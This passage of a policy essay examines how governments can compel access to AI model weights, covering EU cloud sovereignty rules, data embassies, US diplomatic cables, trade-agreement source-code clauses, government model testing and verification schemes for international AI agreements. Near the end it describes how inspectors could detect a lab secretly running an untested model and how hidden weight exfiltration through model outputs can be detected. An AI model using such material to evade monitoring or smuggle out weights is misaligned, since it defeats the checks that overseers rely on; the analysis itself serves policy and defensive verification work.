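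Level 3 is the first level that changes who can receive a foreign order. Its exception depends on the law of the owner's country, which must, among other conditions, have an EU decision that its data protection is adequate, keep its market open to EU cloud companies, and be unable to compel providers to degrade or disrupt their services. The United States would struggle with the last condition, because its sanctions and export control laws allow it to compel such disruption. But the Commission would decide which countries qualify after the Act had passed, and might come under heavy American pressure. Irion wants it to consult the public first and publish its reasons for recognising any country.

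At level 4, the provider must also show that no foreign state or company has effective control over how the software components are designed, developed or maintained. A service like S3NS might reach level 3 but not level 4, because Google develops the software it runs.

Despite the proposal's title, the four levels apply to cloud computing services, not to AI models as such. Inside Global Tech says a separate purchasing rule covers both. That rule would require public authorities to give bidders some credit for strengthening the EU's technology supply chain, up to a suggested 15 points out of 120. Chavez, however, describes the four levels as sorting "cloud and AI services", and the Commission's explanatory text also mentions AI services in connection with them.

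European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the EU's cybersecurity agency counts applications used over the internet as cloud services. A hosted chatbot looks like one. If so, a chatbot that a ministry buys from an American lab would need the required level, while a model that the ministry downloads and runs on its own machines probably wouldn't. Whether the weights are a "software component" is harder to settle. If they are, a level 4 service couldn't use a model that an American or Chinese lab develops and maintains, even on European servers.

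The proposal isn't law. European Parliament Research still listed it as in progress on 18 November 2026, and EconoTimes reports that the governments aim to adopt it by the end of 2027. The Parliament and the member states' governments have an equal say, according to the Parliament's summary of the procedure, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Parliament already has a draft report. One dispute is whether to extend the compulsory levels to private companies that run critical services. The telecoms association Connect Europe has urged the Parliament to be careful about doing so, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

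### Whether ownership rules are worth the cost

The Commission mainly argues that Europe depends on very few suppliers and that all the large ones are under foreign jurisdiction. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and hasn't recovered. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the market. They are subject to foreign laws on data access that may conflict with fundamental rights in the EU, and a foreign government could disrupt their services. The proposal therefore combines the four levels with measures to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

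Chavez thinks this would take years and billions of euros, with an uncertain return. He distinguishes between the American power to demand data and the power to cut off a service, which European politicians often conflate. European ownership helps guard against data demands if no US company can reach the data. It helps much less against a cutoff, because a European cloud may still need American chips, software, models and updates.

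Irion makes the opposite criticism, that the proposal is likely to preserve the status quo. About 70% of public sector activities would stay at level 1 without anyone assessing whether they need a higher level, because the higher levels are only for activities that help preserve public order. The criteria also leave out hardware, which considerably weakens the Commission's case when applied to AI, since a European provider would probably still run its models on NVIDIA's chips.

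Ownership rules can still protect data despite these criticisms. A health ministry that moves its chatbot logs to a European provider with no American business has taken them out of reach of a US warrant. This holds even if the provider's chips came from California, because a delivered chip doesn't give an American judge access to the data on it. The ministry is still exposed to a cutoff of new chips and updates, but that is a different and usually slower risk.

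The drawbacks are harder to judge. The ministry may have to give up the best models, because the leading American labs mostly offer theirs only through their own services and American clouds. It could run a downloadable model instead, but the best of those are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. That trade may be sensible for police files or intelligence work, but it probably isn't for most office work.

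None of this would help Lab A against its own government. If Lab A moved its Frankfurt copy from the US cloud company to a French one, American prosecutors could no longer get the weights from the US cloud company, but they could still subpoena Lab A. A French lab would gain more from such a move, as long as its American staff couldn't download the weights.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law. The first belongs to Estonia. Russian-speaking hackers attacked Estonian government websites and banks in 2007, and officials later began planning for a cyberattack or invasion that would destroy the state's records. Estonia keeps many of those records, such as the land and population registers, only in digital form. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies in a data centre there.

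The Vienna Convention of 1961 protects ordinary embassies, but it wasn't clear that it would cover servers in someone else's data centre. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg therefore grants the protection directly. Luxembourg's officials can't enter Estonia's part of the data centre without permission, and they can't search or requisition anything in it. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

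Gulf states want to offer this to customers as well as governments. Since 2018 Bahrain has had a law that puts foreign customers' data in its data centres under the law of the customer's own country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three versions of the idea:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would keep its own data and systems under its own law, as Estonia does.
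- In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state, and could serve other customers there under the foreign state's law.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would host foreign customers' data under the law of a state that the Saudi government had approved. Saudi authorities would help to enforce that state's court orders.

The law was still a draft at the end of 2025 and may have taken effect since. The UAE has used agreements with individual countries. Its February 2025 AI agreement with France included plans for "virtual data embassies" in both countries, and G42 has promoted the idea to other governments.

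A data embassy puts files beyond the reach of the host state only. The files are still subject to the law of whichever state the arrangement designates. The virtual hub would even strengthen that state's reach, since its courts would have local help in enforcing their orders.

If the United States and the UAE agreed to treat Lab A's part of the data centre as a data embassy, Emirati prosecutors could no longer lawfully search it or order the local firm to copy the weights. Lab A would benefit because it would have to deal only with the US government, which it already has to obey. But no such agreement is publicly known, and it would go much further than Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg. Luxembourg agreed to protect another state's public records, whereas the UAE would be giving up its criminal jurisdiction over a private company's machines.

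The agreement also wouldn't change who controls the building. If Emirati officials broke the agreement and copied the weights, the US government could protest or retaliate but couldn't undo the copying. Luxembourg is a safe place for Estonia's records partly because it is a fellow member of the EU and NATO with no reason to want them. The UAE is investing heavily in its own AI, so it may have a reason to want the weights. Lab A should therefore encrypt them even if it has a data embassy.

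### The security terms between the United States and the UAE

The existing agreements between the United States and the United Arab Emirates address a different danger. In 2024 Microsoft invested in G42 under terms that both governments backed. The US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025 is an agreement between the governments themselves and includes security standards, audits and joint oversight. When it was announced, the US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the planned data centres and the UAE would align its national security rules with American ones.

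Chavez notes that these terms mostly protect against the diversion of American chips or models to someone the United States hasn't approved, such as a Chinese company. A copy of Lab A's weights that went from Abu Dhabi to China would be a clear breach. The publicly known terms don't require Emirati courts and police to leave an American lab's files alone.

The US promise of chips to the UAE may protect Lab A better than the security terms do. The Trump administration has promised continued access to American chips as long as the UAE keeps to those terms, and officials called the promise "ironclad" after the first working group meeting in spring 2026. An Emirati government that seized a US lab's weights would risk its chip supply, and the weights would be of limited use without chips. This deters seizure only while the UAE needs American chips more than it wants the model, and only if the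 US government would find out. The deterrent is also weaker at a site run by a local firm, like Lab A's, because no American operator is there to notice a seizure.

### The US government's reply

The US State Department has sent its diplomats at least four cables in a year in response to these measures. Three of them, all from Secretary of State Marco Rubio, deal directly with data or AI.

On 18 February 2026 Rubio told diplomats to oppose data localisation and other limits on moving data between countries. The reasons given, according to *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*, a Reuters report published by CP24, were that such laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and help governments censor. Rubio criticised the GDPR as too burdensome and told diplomats to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States,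 Japan, Canada and others set up in 2022 as a less restrictive way to protect personal data. The Dutch cloud expert Bert Hubert told Reuters that the previous administration had tried to woo European customers, while this one was demanding that they disregard their own privacy rules.

The cable of 16 July followed the suspension of Anthropic's models. Rubio didn't name the company, but he told diplomats to deny that the US government has a "kill switch" over American technology, according to Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026). They were to argue that pausing narrow uses of a product, or testing it for 30 days before release, does not amount to one. They were also to present American AI as the best available, pitch American AI infrastructure with a message ending "They build it. It's yours," and describe attempts to build a rival from scratch as a waste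 of money.

This was a poor description of the June order, which was broad. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations had some sympathy for the government's safety concerns, but he told Reuters that its habit of using tariffs and sanctions against friendly countries made the pitch hard to sell.

On 23 November Rubio named SecNumCloud, the proposed EU Act and a debate in Malaysia as signs that objections to the CLOUD Act were turning into rules that shut American companies out of public contracts. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (2026) reports that diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign governments.

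1. American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and review by judges. This is true of criminal warrants, but judges scrutinise Section 702 directives much less closely.
2. Many other countries claim similar powers. This is plainly right, as the EU's own e-Evidence Regulation and Canada's case against OVHcloud show.
3. Nobody should equate the CLOUD Act with China's data laws, which lack due process and appeals. This is also fair, since no company could expect to fight China's security agencies in court as Microsoft fought its US warrant.

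The second argument is the strongest but helps Rubio the least, because if many states claim this power, a European ministry has more reason to choose a provider that answers only to its own state. None of the arguments changes the American powers.

### Chavez's proposal that Washington limit itself

Chavez accepts that no contract or corporate structure can override a US order, and concludes that only the US government can give allies the assurance they want. He proposes that the government make binding commitments on both powers to allies and trusted partners that meet security commitments of their own.

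When a customer is a foreign government body or runs critical infrastructure, he would have US investigators take data demands first to the customer or its government. The customer would get notice and a chance to object. Notifying the target would defeat the purpose of Section 702 surveillance, so there he wants Congress to write into law the existing privacy safeguards, which now rest on a 2022 executive order that any president can revoke.

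His more detailed rules on cutoffs would let the government cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users or stealing model weights. The government would normally have to give notice, name its legal authority and let the partner fix the problem first. Hospitals and other essential services would keep their AI systems even during a full cutoff. If officials were worried about a model rather than a particular country, they would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the danger, which would rule out another order like the one in June.

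One case behind this proposal involves the International Criminal Court. After the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. The company later corrected that statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose Microsoft's service altogether.

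Chavez would start with contracts under the American AI Exports Program, through which the government supports sales of American AI abroad, and later put the rules into law. Contracts alone would offer weak protection, because a later president could drop a promise about cutoffs as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's executive order on AI. Congress could pass a law that would be harder to undo, but it would have to limit powers that many of its members want the president to have.

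The most convincing precedent Chavez gives is a technical change to GPS. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal, but it stopped in 2000 and in 2007 committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. A government can't secretly go back on that kind of promise. The nearest equivalent in AI is a system that a foreign customer runs alone, with its own keys and a copy of the model that nobody can switch off remotely. American labs have good reason to refuse this for their best models, because the customer's government could then take the weights.

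## What compelled access means for international agreements on AI

Governments that agree to limit dangerous AI will want to verify each other's compliance, so they will need some access to models in other countries. But a state that gets access to a model may also be able to compel a copy. China, for example, would be very unlikely to let one of its labs keep unpublished weights in Virginia for American inspectors to test, because a foreign lab's weights on US servers are a plausible target for surveillance under Section 702. When a state can compel a copy, labs and rival governments have a reason to keep weights out of its reach, which also prevents its inspectors from testing them.

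### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Compelled access to model weights resembles a problem that trade agreements already address. Some governments made software companies hand over their source code before they could sell in the country, and many of these agreements now forbid this. Article 19.16 of the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), as published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, begins "No Party shall require the transfer of, or access to, a source code". The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code, and it applies when a government makes transfer or access a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

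Regulators and courts can still require a company to make its code available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. A grand jury could therefore subpoena a Canadian lab's code without breaking the agreement. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that the exception is too narrow, because an agency may need to see the code before it can justify an investigation and because the clause limits independent audits. The criticism is fair for investigations, but "inspection" and "examination" are broad words, and a programme that tested each model individually would probably qualify for the exception.

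The CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, has a similar ban in Article 14.17. The ban covers only "mass-market software", excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and doesn't mention algorithms. It has no general exception for regulators, so a government that wanted code for a safety test would have to rely on the pact's wider exceptions, such as the one for security.

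Neither agreement mentions weights. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from an association of trade compliance staff, also notes that Article 19.16 doesn't mention them. The better reading is that the article covers the code that runs a model but not its weights. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and a lab could argue that its weights are part of the algorithm because they determine what the model calculates at each step. But the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and nobody writes weights as code.

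Some newer US agreements use wording that fits weights better. In agreements signed in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia each promised not to make US companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Secret weights are clearly proprietary knowledge. However, only US companies benefit from these promises, and a lab would still need to check that the relevant agreement was in force.

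These clauses could matter for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would make developers provide code and weights before releasing a model in the United States. A Canadian lab would then have to hand over source code as a condition of sale. The US government would have to defend this requirement as an examination or invoke the USMCA's broad national security exception.

These clauses don't help Lab A with either of its foreign copies, since neither the EU nor the UAE is publicly known to have made such a promise to the United States. Even where a clause applies, a lab usually has to persuade its own government to bring the case. ICPA found no completed trade panel ruling on the USMCA's digital chapter.

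The parties could add a side letter about weights, but ICPA had found no proposed text by October 2026. In July, the United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form, which leaves the chapter binding but subjects the whole agreement to annual reviews. Talks between the United States and Canada have been suspended since August, so the parties seem unlikely to clarify the matter soon.

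### What labs show government testers

Most government testing of frontier models happens by consent. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, and labs may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) adds that they build on earlier partnerships that the government had renegotiated.

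Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute unprotected versions of its models, along with internal documents about its safeguards.

The British institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos shows how much officials can learn this way. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The same work would take people about 20 hours.

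Neither institute is publicly known to have held a closed lab's weights. The Pentagon came closer when it ran Claude on a national security system that Anthropic couldn't see into, but officials may not have been able to copy the model.

CAISI depends on the labs' consent because its legal power to demand models is doubtful. Ball and Frazier looked for a law that would let the president require testing before release. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, and concluded that compelled disclosure of a model doesn't fit neatly into the Defense Production Act. They argued that a short voluntary testing period would suit the labs too, because it was the best way to avoid a compulsory one.

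### The June order and the September accord

A month later, President Trump created a voluntary system through an order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A lab may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

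The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. It doesn't mention weights or define access, so a lab can provide access through an interface without handing over the weight files.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the system "voluntary in form". The order's section on model access doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, but the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore send Anthropic its export control letter ten days later without contradicting the order.

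The White House finalised its detailed framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A day earlier, 28 groups with very different politics had asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that Congress couldn't write good rules without seeing the framework and that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller labs.

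The most important unanswered question for other countries is whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner (2026) raised it in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. If the framework does stop this sharing, Britain could lose its early access to American models. Allies would then have to trust American test results or use their own compulsory powers, such as Article 92 of the EU's AI Act.

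The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, doesn't fill this gap. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists its four commitments:

- internal controls that track a model's dangerous capabilities;
- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an external auditor to check them;
- an independent board committee to oversee the work.

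None of the terms gives a government access to a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as telling companies to police themselves. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

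The auditors could eventually be useful abroad, because a foreign regulator that trusted their findings might not need to inspect the model itself. The companies would first have to share the findings, and the auditors would have to be independent enough for a foreign government to believe them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, but it is unclear whether that would settle either point.

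### When voluntary access turns into compulsion

Anthropic's experience in June gave labs a reason to be careful. The company had let the government preview its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer, but still received the export control letter. The government also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

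The Commerce Department imposed the controls in response to the reported jailbreak and might have done so even if Anthropic had shown it nothing, so their timing doesn't show that the preview caused them. HSF Kramer thinks the threat of sudden controls makes it risky for a lab to stay out of the voluntary system, and that Anthropic's cooperation afterwards may have worked better than a lawsuit.

A lab with good reason to take part in testing still has to decide how much to share. A nervous lab can give officials a finished model through an interface and withhold the version without safeguards, the unreleased models and the internal documents. It would be formally cooperating, but the testers would learn much less, and outsiders couldn't easily tell that the disclosure was incomplete.

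Labs would also be less willing to cooperate if agencies were careless with the information they receive. Ball and Frazier warn that labs could then decide that "cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership."

If American labs fear being forced to hand over their weights, they are more likely to stop cooperating with a foreign government's testers than with those of the US government. They depend on the US government for contracts and export licences, so they will probably keep talking to CAISI, but they can more easily stop working with a small country's testers. A foreign testing institute would therefore do well to promise in writing that it won't ask for the weights or share what it learns with police or intelligence agencies. The promise would be more convincing if the country's law prevented a later government from breaking it.

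### Checking a model without taking a copy

Several researchers have tried to design inspections that would work even between rivals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks on whether large AI projects follow agreed rules about models, data and code. One layer uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors would get only the access needed to check compliance.

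Suppose two countries agree that labs may offer a powerful model to users only after testing it. A simplified version of the technical check could work like this:

1. The lab gives the inspectors a hash, or fingerprint, of the weights.
2. The inspectors test that model on the lab's machines.
3. Once the model is in use, monitoring devices record hashes of what goes into and comes out of the chips. The lab stores the full data.
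4. The inspectors choose some of these records at random, and the lab supplies the data behind them.
5. An isolated computer that both countries trust reruns the samples with the tested weights. It reports only whether the results match.

If they match, the inspectors know that the lab was running the tested model on the occasions they sampled. They don't have to check everything. If a lab secretly used a different model for a fraction *p* of its work, inspectors who checked *n* random samples would catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 samples, they would have about a 95% chance of catching a lab that cheated 1% of the time. Inspectors can check training in a similar way, by rerunning random stretches of it to confirm that the lab used the data and code it declared.

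This calculation assumes that the computer can always recognise a match. In practice, rerunning a model doesn't give identical results, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the calculations. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* presents ways to distinguish this harmless variation from tampering, developed to stop thieves from hiding pieces of the weights in a model's answers. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the paper's method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters, and a state could put more effort into cheating than the researchers could simulate.

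*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists other unsolved problems, including how to store the sensitive data, detect faked records and measure chips' activity with sensors. Some of the devices don't exist yet. The largest gap is that inspectors can sample only the machines they know about. A country could pass every test at its declared data centres while running a secret one, so an agreement would also need a way to find large clusters of chips, such as tracking chip sales and electricity use.

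Nuclear inspectors have faced the problem of checking an object without learning its secrets. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed equipment to measure plutonium from weapons while showing inspectors only a red or green light. They built prototypes but never used them in real inspections. The plutonium's owner had to be sure that the machine wouldn't leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure that the owner hadn't rigged it. An AI inspection would need both assurances about the computer in step 5.

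*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is cautious about what technology can do soon, and expects low-tech methods to be critical if countries need an agreement in the near future. It favours keeping a model's weights in a few guarded places when every use of that model must be monitored, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from removing them. It also recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspections reveal fewer secrets.

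Keeping weights in a few places makes them easier to monitor, but also easier for the host state to seize. The best option is probably to keep them in the lab's home state and let foreign inspectors examine them there. The home government can usually compel the lab to give access already, so the inspections wouldn't expose the weights to another state's police. Lab A would have to bring its most capable model back from Frankfurt and the UAE.

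### Whether states should hold weights themselves

Some people think governments should go further and take custody of the most dangerous models. A government with its own copy could run any test it liked and keep an important model working if its developer failed. Supporters also argue that elected officials, rather than a few executives, should control a technology this powerful.

Others prefer an international body. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, is more restrictive. It would require an international agency to authorise AI development beyond set limits, and would treat unauthorised work as an attempt to build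 superintelligence.

The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which countries can buy from if their normal supply fails, is a partial precedent for common ownership of a dangerous asset. An equivalent for AI could store encrypted weights and divide the key between governments, so that no single state could use the model alone.

The comparison fails because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. Inspectors can weigh a uranium stockpile and notice if some is missing. But a government could put one copy of the weights in the shared vault and keep another at home, and inspecting the vault would not reveal the second copy. Custody would work only alongside the checks on data centres described above, and if those checks were reliable, there would be much less need for the vault.

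The stored model would also go out of date, within a quarter if jhallard's estimate for a seized model is right. The custodian would have to demand each new version, and every delivery would be another chance for theft. A national government with the weights could use the model against its own citizens or its neighbours. Dividing the key among officials reduces that danger, but they can still agree to combine their parts.

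Shared custody makes the most sense when several countries have agreed that nobody should use a model but want to keep it for research or as evidence. Inspection would usually be enough for a model in daily use.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced labs, have started to discuss AI, but only in general terms. Axios reported that they announced an official dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China, in its own account, called for keeping AI under human control.

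Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that promise didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks.

As reported, none of this gives either country a right to inspect the other's models or prevents either from compelling access to weights on its own territory. An incident channel doesn't require inspection rights, because one government can warn another about an escaped model without showing how the model works. A promise about military decisions would be much harder to check, because inspectors would need to know how armed forces use their AI systems, and even a complete copy of the weights wouldn't reveal that.
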